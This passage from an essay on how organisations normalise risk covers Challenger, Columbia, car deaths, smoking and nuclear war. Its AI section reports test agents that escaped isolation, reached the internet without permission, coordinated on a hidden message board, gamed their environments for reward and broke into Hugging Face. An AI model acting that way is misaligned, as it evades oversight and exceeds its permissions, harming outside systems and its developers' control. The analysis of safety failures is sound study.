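| April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring eroded by 0.032 inches | Leak tests at higher pressure would reveal a ring that could not seal |

In 1984, damage that nobody had expected was given a permitted maximum. This calculated maximum was about 5% below the damage that a ring had withstood in tests. The April 1985 flight then produced almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation only applied if the primary ring sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for one type of joint, it should be suspect for the other type too.

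Mulloy responded to the April damage by imposing a launch constraint, which meant that the shuttle should not fly until somebody had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and for Challenger.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, argued that the critical decision was the first one, when engineers who had expected no damage found some and called it acceptable. Later reviews used that decision as a precedent. The process ran as follows:

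1. Inspectors find damage that the design did not predict.
2. Engineers analyse it and conclude that the shuttle can fly with it.
3. The shuttle returns safely, and they take this as support for the analysis.
4. The next review compares any new damage with what earlier reviews accepted, instead of with the original expectation of none.

At the time, the signs were hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, there were often several without any, so engineers thought they had fixed the fault. The January 1985 launch came after three nights at about 20°F (−7°C), a cold spell they considered unlikely to recur in Florida. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and they took this as evidence that they understood the joint.

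NASA's own leak test caused part of the erosion. When NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Before the change, one of the first nine flights had shown damage or escaping gas at the joints between the main segments, compared with more than half of the flights afterwards. Engineers knew about this effect and expected the erosion, but they thought it more important to make sure that the rings were in position.

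Vaughan also stressed the setting. The shuttle came back from every mission with something wrong. In a 1981 procedure called "The Acceptable Risk Process", NASA recognised that some risk would remain after every precaution and required staff to analyse it before each flight. "Acceptable risk" became an everyday phrase. NASA had also sold the shuttle to Congress as a service that would largely pay for itself, so it had to keep to a schedule. Engineers needed quantitative data to stop a launch, but NASA would not halt flights so that they could collect it.

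The evening before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching because of the cold. Challenger launched anyway, with its joints at 31°F. The engineers had data from tests in early 1985, in which a sealing ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had still not regained it after ten minutes. But that night managers compared only the flights on which rings had been damaged, and these showed no clear pattern with temperature. The commission later compared all the flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

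The commission blamed managers. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct", and that managers had followed every rule for launch decisions. This last claim seems too strong, because Marshall did not tell the next level of management about the launch constraint, although NASA required it to. Marshall also did not enter the 1981 erosion in its system for tracking problems, although it entered other faults there.

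Some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his management in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, but told the commission he had said so "not to the right people". Vaughan's account describes the official decisions better than it describes what everyone involved believed. But she pointed out that the engineers who objected the night before the launch had recommended flying on earlier occasions.

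### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that the programme's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

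The record of past rockets did not support the lower figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

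Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". An O-ring had eroded by a third of its radius, and officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a load it should have carried easily, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

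To find out whether the boosters were a special case, Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on the last flight. NASA had at first required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the running time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to individual parts. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the shortest running time at which it had found one. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer than that had cracked. Finally, officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition none had failed. Feynman acknowledged that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be safe, but NASA had loosened the certification rule much as it had loosened the limits on O-ring erosion.

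NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after losing two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than 1 in a million.

### What a run of safe flights is worth

Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Each safe flight was some evidence of safety. Bayesian reasoning, which updates an earlier estimate in proportion to new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much.

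Suppose that an analyst starts with the record of earlier rockets, 1 failure in 25. The shuttle is a different machine, so the analyst gives that record little weight and treats it as if it came from only 25 flights. The estimate then changes as follows:

- before the first flight: 1 failure in 25
- after 24 safe flights: 1 failure in 49
- after the loss of Challenger: 2 failures in 50, or 1 in 25 again

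The 24 successes halve the estimate, and the accident returns it to its starting value. To get from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000 by this method, the analyst would need almost 100,000 safe flights. An analyst who gave more weight to the older rockets would need many more.

This calculation is too generous to NASA, because it treats a flight that came back with burned seals as a plain success. Suppose instead that an engineer is 90% sure the joint is sound. Hot gas reaches the rings on 1 flight in 100 if the joint is sound and on 1 in 2 if it is flawed, and with a flawed joint 1 in 25 of those flights ends in disaster. A shuttle then lands safely with a burned ring. The engineer can compare the two explanations:

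- sound joint: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009
- flawed joint: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.048

The burned ring alone would raise the chance that the joint is flawed from 10% to 85%. Taking the safe landing into account lowers it only to 84% (0.048 ÷ 0.057). These numbers are invented, but a safe landing is weak evidence of a sound joint whenever flawed joints usually survive too. NASA's reviews gave most of the weight to the landing, though the burned ring was much stronger evidence. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

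### Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam fell off the external fuel tank and struck its wing. Foam had been coming off for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, told reporters "We were comfortable with it" as he held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that hit the wing.

Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Before both, engineers treated unexpected damage as acceptable, and each safe return strengthened their belief that it did not threaten the flight. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, kept better records of faults and set up a safety office at its headquarters. But the safety offices at its individual centres still got their money from the programmes they checked. Congress and the White House later cut NASA's budget,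 and NASA cut its safety staff. According to Vaughan, the growing number of successful missions made these cuts seem reasonable. Many people at NASA also believed that so many reforms must have made it a different organisation.

The official Columbia investigation reached much the same conclusions, listing "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes. This is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the investigation's staff, and a note in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits her with most of the chapter that compares the accidents. She therefore shaped much of the official interpretation, though the history of foam strikes is independent of her work.

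### Hindsight and other objections

Warning signs seem obvious to anyone who knows about the accident that followed, as Vaughan herself pointed out. The shuttle had millions of parts, and many of them gave trouble, but NASA did stop flights for faults it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. An investigator who starts with the part that failed can trace a long history of people tolerating it, but seldom looks for faults that people tolerated for just as long without harm. If an organisation accepts 100 faults and one of them kills somebody, the records of the other 99 may look much the same, so repeated acceptance by itself is a poor predictor of disaster.

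Other failures may be impossible to recognise beforehand because nobody yet knows enough to interpret the signs. Better management would not prevent such accidents, and calling them normalisation would blame people for missing what they could not have seen. Challenger does not fit this description well, since engineers had measured the effect of cold and written memos about the danger. The objection may apply more strongly to AI, where developers are still discovering what their systems can do.

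People can also apply the label too freely. Vaughan saw a similar process in athletes' drug use, the abuse of prisoners in Iraq and the collapse of the energy company Enron. An idea applied to such different cases may explain little about any of them. Relaxing a limit can also be a sign of learning. Thiokol learned something about its rings when it found that one still sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Mulloy had learned much less from the five previous safe flights when he waived the launch constraint for a sixth time.

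A stricter use of the term would require evidence that an organisation had a clear expectation, that the people in charge knew events had departed from it, that they decided to accept the departure, and that they judged later events by the looser standard. The O-ring case meets all four conditions.

### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

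The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the 27 June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from OpenAI's longer technical report.

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal service, which agents went on to use as a message board.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month.
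- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.
- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity brought down the internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were reaching the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July.
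- **19 to 21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Fifty-four days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the decision to stop the tests. OpenAI conceded in August that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

These events meet only some of the four conditions. OpenAI expected the agents to stay isolated, and they did not. But it says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, whereas the people who approved each NASA flight knew that the rings were eroding. The decision on 27 June looks most like NASA's first acceptance of damage, though the comparison depends on whether the staff on call judged the behaviour harmless or failed to realise what it was. The published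 reports also do not show OpenAI adopting a looser standard for later tests. It repaired a fault and started again without understanding the cause. This was dangerous, but "missed warnings" describes it better than "normalisation".

Two details do resemble Vaughan's account. AI researchers have known for at least a decade that models sometimes find unintended ways to score well, and most of these shortcuts are simple. Staff who see such behaviour regularly may not be alarmed by another example, just as NASA's engineers were used to shuttles coming back damaged. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that during one run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sometimes received credit for answers they had obtained that way. However, it found this afterwards, using monitoring methods it had improved with lessons from the investigation, so nobody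 had seen the rising trend in June.

### Pauses, restarts and recurrences

OpenAI reacted strongly once it knew about the breach. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was tightening controls, even though this would slow research. A week later it said it had deactivated the research model involved, which it had never planned to release. It delayed some of its largest training runs and the release of its next model, Astra, and brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. By contrast, the Presidential Commission found that management had never called for shuttle flights to stop while the O-ring problem was being solved.

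Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks, in which their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, covered three organisations and tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

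OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training again got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, announced a much wider pause in training and testing its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later version of Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

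The response in September is the best evidence against normalisation. In May, work continued after an agent reached the internet. Four months later, a similar event stopped a training run and led to a general pause. If OpenAI had been following the pattern of the shuttle programme, it would have become more willing to continue after each event. The company also sacrificed something by shelving the release, which makes that decision better evidence than a promise to be careful.

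After the earlier incident, OpenAI restarted training with new safeguards, and an agent got past them about three weeks later. This suggests that the company was again too confident that it had fixed the problem, though it doesn't show that the company had lowered its standards. OpenAI had also said in its first statement that it expected such incidents to become more common. That forecast may be accurate, but people who expect an event are less likely to treat it as a reason to stop.

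Late disclosure is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported in November that OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed subsequent escapes weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company may delay because it no longer finds an escape remarkable, because it is still investigating, or because it is embarrassed. Only the first would be normalisation. The US government had not announced any duty to report escapes, so nobody outside the companies could say how many there had been or whether they were becoming more frequent.

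The pauses also came soon after a public embarrassment, when almost any organisation would be cautious. NASA also made extensive reforms after Challenger, but they weakened over years of successful flights and smaller budgets. A better test will be whether an AI company still stops work for a minor escape after a long period without a serious one, particularly if a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

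*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on Feynman's warning about the O-rings to argue that AI developers should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. This would reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the launch, when they had to show that flying was dangerous. If OpenAI had applied the same principle to its tests, the staff on call on 27 June would have stopped the evaluation until somebody could explain what the agents were doing and show that it was safe to continue.

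## How a society gets used to a technology's death toll

A whole society can get used to a danger, as NASA got used to burned O-rings, until few people remember the stricter standard it once had. In American cities, for example, most people went from seeing cars as dangerous intruders to accepting that streets were mainly for motor traffic in little more than a decade. Historians can still read their arguments about it in newspapers, court records and trade journals.

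### When drivers took the blame

Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. By 1923 the toll was about 17,000 to 18,000 a year. Three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of the pedestrians who died in cities were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

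Most city people thought of the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played in it and adults crossed wherever they liked. The law largely favoured them. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists", and juries usually made the driver pay, regardless of the circumstances. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* cites a New York traffic judge who explained in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could limit or withdraw, not an inherent right. Safety parades included floats showing cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the street.

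The obvious remedy was to make cars slow. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour, but the police could hardly enforce such limits. In Cincinnati 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for governors, devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. The local motor trade paid for a massive campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it, by 7 to 1 according to a newspaper headline. Police chiefs still favoured governors by 318 to 161 in a survey published in 1926.

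A speed governor, which limits how fast a car can go, would have built a risk threshold into the machine. It would also have removed much of the reason to buy a car, because a car's main advantage over a horse or a crowded streetcar was speed.

### How the blame moved to pedestrians

The Cincinnati vote convinced the motor industry, which called itself "motordom", that it had to change what people thought streets were for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned in 1920 that publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted city people to believe that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

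After new state laws made employers responsible for industrial accidents, factory safety posters began to feature Otto Nobetter, a foolish worker who maimed himself every week. The posters passed some of the responsibility back to workers by making careless ones look ridiculous. Motordom followed this model by ridiculing pedestrians with the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city.

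Safety campaigns discouraged jaywalking. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed cards to pedestrians who cut across street corners, explaining that this had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but that "conditions have changed!" Two years later, campaigners in New York distributed 600,000 similar cards. In San Francisco, mock outdoor courts lectured pedestrians in front of crowds. In a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

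Many people resented this. The *New York Times* had called "jaywalker" a "truly shocking name" in 1915, and one Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by deliberately crossing in the wrong places. Others tried and failed to popularise "jay driver". John Hertz, president of Chicago's Yellow Cab Company, told people they lived in a "motor age" and needed a sense of responsibility to match. Motordom also used the language of political freedom, claiming that drivers, though a minority, had rights that restrictions would violate. By 1930 most people agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles.

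The campaigners whom Norton quotes argued about who was at fault, not about how many deaths cars were worth. This was effective because a death with its own explanation, such as a careless pedestrian or a drunken driver, seems to call for no judgement on the total, so nobody had to defend 18,000 deaths a year.

Other historians have argued more simply that Americans preferred cars and rebuilt their cities to suit them. Norton rejects this and says that neither a democratic majority nor a free market produced the change. The Cincinnati result fits both accounts, because voters rejected the limit overwhelmingly, but only after a well-funded campaign by the people who sold cars. There were no opinion polls to show which account is right, and judges, editors and writers of angry letters may not have spoken for everyone. Still, the record shows that people once held drivers to a much stricter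 standard, and that an organised industry set out to change it.

### The toll a century later

About 40,000 people a year now die on American roads, and the World Health Organization puts the worldwide toll at about 1.2 million. The United States also has three times as many people as it did in 1923, so the yearly risk per person has fallen:

- 1923: 17,500 deaths among about 112 million people, or 1 in 6,400
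- today: 40,000 deaths among about 340 million people, or 1 in 8,500

The risk has fallen by about a quarter, while public outrage has fallen much further. Today's risk is still above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public living near a British industrial plant.

Part of the change in attitude may be reasonable. Americans drive far more than they did in 1923 and get more travel for each death. Pedestrians' share of the deaths has also fallen from three-quarters to less than a fifth. Most victims are now in vehicles, and many chose to drive, so in Starr's terms much of the toll has moved from involuntary to voluntary risk. But that choice is limited in a town where people cannot reach work or a supermarket without a car, and towns took that form partly because motordom won the argument.

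### The same question without the car

In *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis tested whether people judge driving by the same standards as other activities. They coined the word for the unconscious assumption that travel is, and must remain, mainly by car.

In October 2016 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,157 UK adults, chosen to represent the national population. A random 1,053 responded to five statements about motoring, and the other 1,104 responded to the same statements with a word or two changed so that they concerned something else. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. The cycling news site road.cc reported the percentages for three of the five pairs.

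| Statement | Driving version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't do this in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes | Driving: 17% agreed | Smoking: 75% agreed |
| The police should act if someone leaves this in the street and it is stolen | A car: 87% agreed | Other belongings: 37% agreed |
| Risk is a natural part of this, and people doing it must accept possible serious injury | Driving: 61% agreed | Working: 31% agreed |

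The researchers also asked whether society must accept the harm from driving, or from alcohol, because expecting people to cut down is pointless. The answers differed here too, though by less. In the remaining pair, there was no significant difference between people's opposition to a delivery driver bending safety rules for profit and their opposition to a chef doing so. Walker and colleagues suggest that people can recognise dangerous driving when the driver belongs to a separate group, but excuse it when it resembles what they and their friends do.

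They go too far in calling it "nonsensical" to judge toxic fumes differently depending on the source, because a person can consistently object to cigarettes and accept cars if cars are more useful. Americans seem to think cars are more useful. In *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), people rated the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and motor vehicles scored 60 while smoking scored 13, the lowest of all. Similarly, someone who expects the police to look for a stolen car but not for a bag left on the pavement may just be thinking about what people normally leave in the street.

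The question about injury at work provides the experiment's best evidence for a double standard about risk itself. Respondents were twice as likely to say that drivers must accept the chance of serious injury as to say the same of workers, even though work is at least as useful as driving and millions of people drive for work.

Non-drivers answered most questions much as drivers did, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. They objected more often to car fumes (31% against 18%). Both figures are higher than the 17% for the whole sample, so they must have been calculated on a different base, and only the direction of the difference is reliable.

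The researchers admitted choosing questions that were likely to show a bias. *Why do cars get a free ride* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025), a follow-up with some new questions, asked 2,035 people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands to rate both versions of each statement on a seven-point scale. The contrast between cigarette and car fumes was again large, at 2.15 points. People were also slightly more tolerant of loud cars than of loud music, and slightly less inclined to hold motorists responsible for harm than operators of other dangerous machinery.

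The other two pairs of questions produced the opposite result. Respondents preferred taxing non-cyclists to support cyclists over taxing non-drivers to support drivers. They were also less likely to say that nothing can be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease. The bias in favour of cars therefore depends on the question, and people's tolerance of road deaths does not seem to come from a belief that the deaths are unavoidable.

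### Why some risks are easier to live with

In their 1978 survey, Fischhoff and colleagues found that the nine characteristics on which people rated a risk overlapped heavily. For example, a risk that people think they cannot control also tends to be one that could kill many at once. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many related ratings, and found two, which Paul Slovic later called "dread" and "unknown". A risk is high on dread if it is catastrophic, probably fatal, hard to control and frightening at a gut level. It is high on the unknown dimension if it is new, its effects are delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

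Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Two dimensions, similar to those in the original survey, accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings. Cars and nuclear power scored differently on these dimensions, reflecting how differently people think about the two technologies.

| Scale from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people one at a time (1) or in large numbers (7) | 4.1 | 6.0 |
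| People think about it calmly (1) or with dread (7) | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Uncontrollable (1) or controllable (7) | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| New (1) or old (7) | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Those exposed know the risk precisely (1) or not at all (7) | 2.1 | 3.6 |

A toll of 40,000 road deaths a year is about 110 a day. If they happened in one daily plane crash, airlines would stop flying within the week. On the roads, they happen in about 110 separate places. Each is usually blamed on a driver, a pedestrian or the weather, and the next day's drivers have no particular reason to see themselves as part of a pattern.

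Memory adds to this effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reported that people judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can recall examples. People overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated those that kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times more. Two American newspapers did give car accidents far more coverage than diseases that killed as many people, but they reported the crashes one at a time.

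Drivers' own experience also misleads them. Someone who speeds and follows too closely can make trip after trip without harm, and each safe arrival seems to confirm the driver's skill. In the United States of the 1970s, about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death, a risk that seems too small to justify wearing a seat belt. Over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed was about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 1 in 3. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip, but Slovic and colleagues did not know whether these people would go on to wear them.

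The dread and unknown dimensions explain which risks alarm people, but they are a poor guide to which risks people find acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents said that cars would have to be five to eight times safer to be acceptable, depending on whether they had first thought about benefits or risks. For nuclear power, a less familiar technology, the answer was less than three times. Seventy-five people are too few to give a reliable number, but the result suggests that normalisation had stopped people from asking whether cars were safe enough, even though they did not find the risk acceptable.

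In the 2013 survey, people also rated better-understood risks as larger, other things being equal. Nuclear power was an extreme case on the unknown dimension in 1978. By 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 items on that dimension, but it was still at the extreme on dread. A technology can apparently become familiar within a few decades and still frighten people if they think one accident could kill thousands.

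### A limit for robotaxis

With the arrival of robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, people again have to decide how many road deaths to accept from a new kind of vehicle. In October 2025 an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the American robotaxi company Waymo, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. She said she thought it would. This was a casual prediction of what people will tolerate. She did not say how many deaths they would accept or whether they would be right to accept them.

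Robotaxis are usually compared with human drivers. This is sensible, since a robotaxi ride often replaces a ride with a person at the wheel, but the result depends on which human drivers are used. Suppose people cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the recent American average, and drunk drivers cause 30% of those deaths while driving very few of the miles. Sober drivers then cause about 0.84 deaths per 100 million miles. A robotaxi that caused 1.0 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the sober taxi driver it replaced.

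Deaths are also too rare to test the comparison quickly. A company's cars would have to drive at least 250 million miles without killing anyone before it could be 95% confident that they were safer than the average human driver. At the average human rate, there would be three deaths on average over that distance, and the chance of none would be about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the cars were five times safer, the company would need 1.25 billion miles without a death. Until then, anyone judging robotaxis has to rely on injuries and minor crashes, which are more common, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

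Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be several times safer than human drivers. Americans surveyed in 2013 wanted much the same improvement in ordinary cars, so this demand may not come from a prejudice against machines. They may have thought that the existing death toll was too high, and a new technology gives people an occasion to say so.

Requiring robotaxis to be safer than the average human driver is not automatically the safer choice, because delaying them can also lead to deaths. If robotaxis that were 20% safer than people replaced all driving in the United States, they would prevent about 8,000 deaths a year. Robotaxis that were five times safer would prevent 32,000. If the country refused the first kind for ten years while waiting for the second, up to 80,000 more people could die. The real figure would be much lower, because no fleet could replace every car at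 once, and early deployment might go badly enough to set the technology back.

There are still reasons to ask more of a robotaxi than of a person. A software fault may be present in every car in the fleet, so one mistake can be repeated in many cities before anyone corrects it. Passengers and pedestrians have no control over the software. The deaths would also be harder to explain one by one, because the same company would be driving each time. One early sign of normalisation would be a company answering every death by describing what the pedestrian did wrong, even if the company, like Hayes, was sometimes right.

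The standard of matching human drivers comes from the 1920s argument over cars. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed a petition for cars that could not exceed 25 miles per hour, and they lost. A robotaxi that only has to be as safe as today's drivers is therefore allowed the level of danger that remained after the petition failed.

### How smoking stopped being normal

Societies can also stop accepting a risk they once took for granted. The share of Americans who smoked fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, according to Fox-Glassman and Weber, and the decline had begun before 1978.

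US action against smoking started with evidence of harm to smokers themselves. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress then required warnings on cigarette packets, and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Because these measures treated smoking as a danger that adults chose for themselves, they left people free to smoke in offices, restaurants and aircraft.

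In 1986 another Surgeon General's report concluded that other people's smoke could cause lung cancer in non-smokers. A colleague at the next desk who had only disliked the smell could now complain that the smoke was dangerous. This gave governments much stronger grounds to restrict where people smoked, and by 2007 England had banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and pubs. As people saw less smoking indoors, it came to seem less normal. The research on second-hand smoke identified victims among people who had seemed to be bystanders, whereas the word "jaywalker" had cast people injured by cars as the cause of the problem.

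The evidence on bystanders cannot have been the only cause of the decline in smoking, which had begun before 1986. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws overlapped with it, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. But the evidence does help to explain what people now think. In the 2013 survey, Americans rated smoking among the most dangerous of the 30 activities, yet said it needed to be no more than 1.3 times safer to be acceptable. They also rated it among the most voluntary, and seem to have thought that smokers knew the danger and could take it if they wanted to. In the British experiment, where the statement was about people who have to breathe the smoke, three-quarters objected.

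Even the norm that nobody should smoke in crowded areas is not universal. In Britain, 82% of people in the higher social grades agreed with it, compared with 67% in the lower grades.

Judging by this history, cars would be harder to denormalise than smoking, which had little perceived benefit and which people could give up without moving house or changing jobs. Walker and te Brömmelstroet argue that change is most likely when several parts of people's surroundings, such as their friends, streets and wider culture, support other ways of travelling at the same time. In their American sample, 66% thought they supported travel without cars more than other local people did, and only 8% thought they supported it less, so the car's position may be weaker than it looks. If the respondents resemble their neighbours, these beliefs cannot mostly be right. People who wrongly think they are alone in a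 view have less reason to act on it, so a familiar risk can persist after support for it has faded.

### The war that has not happened

Most people go about their lives without thinking of nuclear war, although the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. It should be very hard to get used to, because it is the opposite of a road accident in almost every respect that the surveys measured. It could kill hundreds of millions of people at once, and individuals can do nothing to prevent it. Unlike road deaths, which became normal because they happened so often, the threat of nuclear war may have become normal because there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

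Research on natural disasters suggests how this happens. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst recent flood as the worst that could occur, and had trouble imagining floods unlike any that had happened before. Purchases of earthquake insurance likewise rise sharply after a quake and fall as memories fade. People have no recent war between nuclear powers to remember, and nobody under 63 was alive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

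President John F. Kennedy later put the odds that the crisis would end in war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy published no calculation, so this too is a casual statement, though he was one of the two people best placed to judge. Even the lower figure is about 100,000 times the three in a million that Compton reportedly set as his limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But Kennedy thought that leaving Soviet missiles in Cuba would be dangerous too, so he saw no safe option.

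The absence of war is only weak evidence that Kennedy exaggerated the risk, because one would usually expect a peaceful ending even if he was right. Suppose a historian initially thinks it equally likely that the chance of war was 1 in 3, Kennedy's lower figure, or only 1 in 100. The crisis had a 67% chance of ending peacefully in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. Knowing that it did end peacefully, the historian should raise the probability that the 1 in 100 estimate is correct only from 50% to about 60%.

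The longer record is not much more informative. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, which made a nuclear war between two armed sides possible. The table shows the chance of getting through the 77 years since then without such a war, if the yearly risk had been constant.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% |
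| 3 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03% |

The record nearly rules out a 1 in 10 risk of war each year. But it only roughly doubles the odds that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100. Over the next century, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 implies about a 10% chance of war, while 1 in 100 implies about 63%.

If a disaster would kill everyone, people can only look back on a history in which it hasn't happened. They would find the same record whether the disaster was unlikely or they were lucky, so some philosophers argue that the record provides little or no evidence about the risk. This argument is weaker for nuclear war than for human extinction, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, who would find a very different record. But the worse the war, the fewer people would be left to count it as evidence.

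Close calls provide more information about risk than quiet years do, just as NASA could learn more from a burned O-ring than from a safe landing. If Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of war, one in three, was about right, the Cuban missile crisis alone carried as much risk as 40 years at a steady 1 in 100 per year.

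## What AI developers and officials have said about acceptable risk

The public learned Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war after the missile crisis was over, whereas people who build AI have given their odds of catastrophe while still building it. Politicians have had to respond. Some of these developers and politicians estimate the risk, some claim it is worth taking, and some deny it exists. People can easily mistake an estimate for a claim that the risk is worth taking, especially when the speaker works for the company taking it.

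### How large they think the risk is

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

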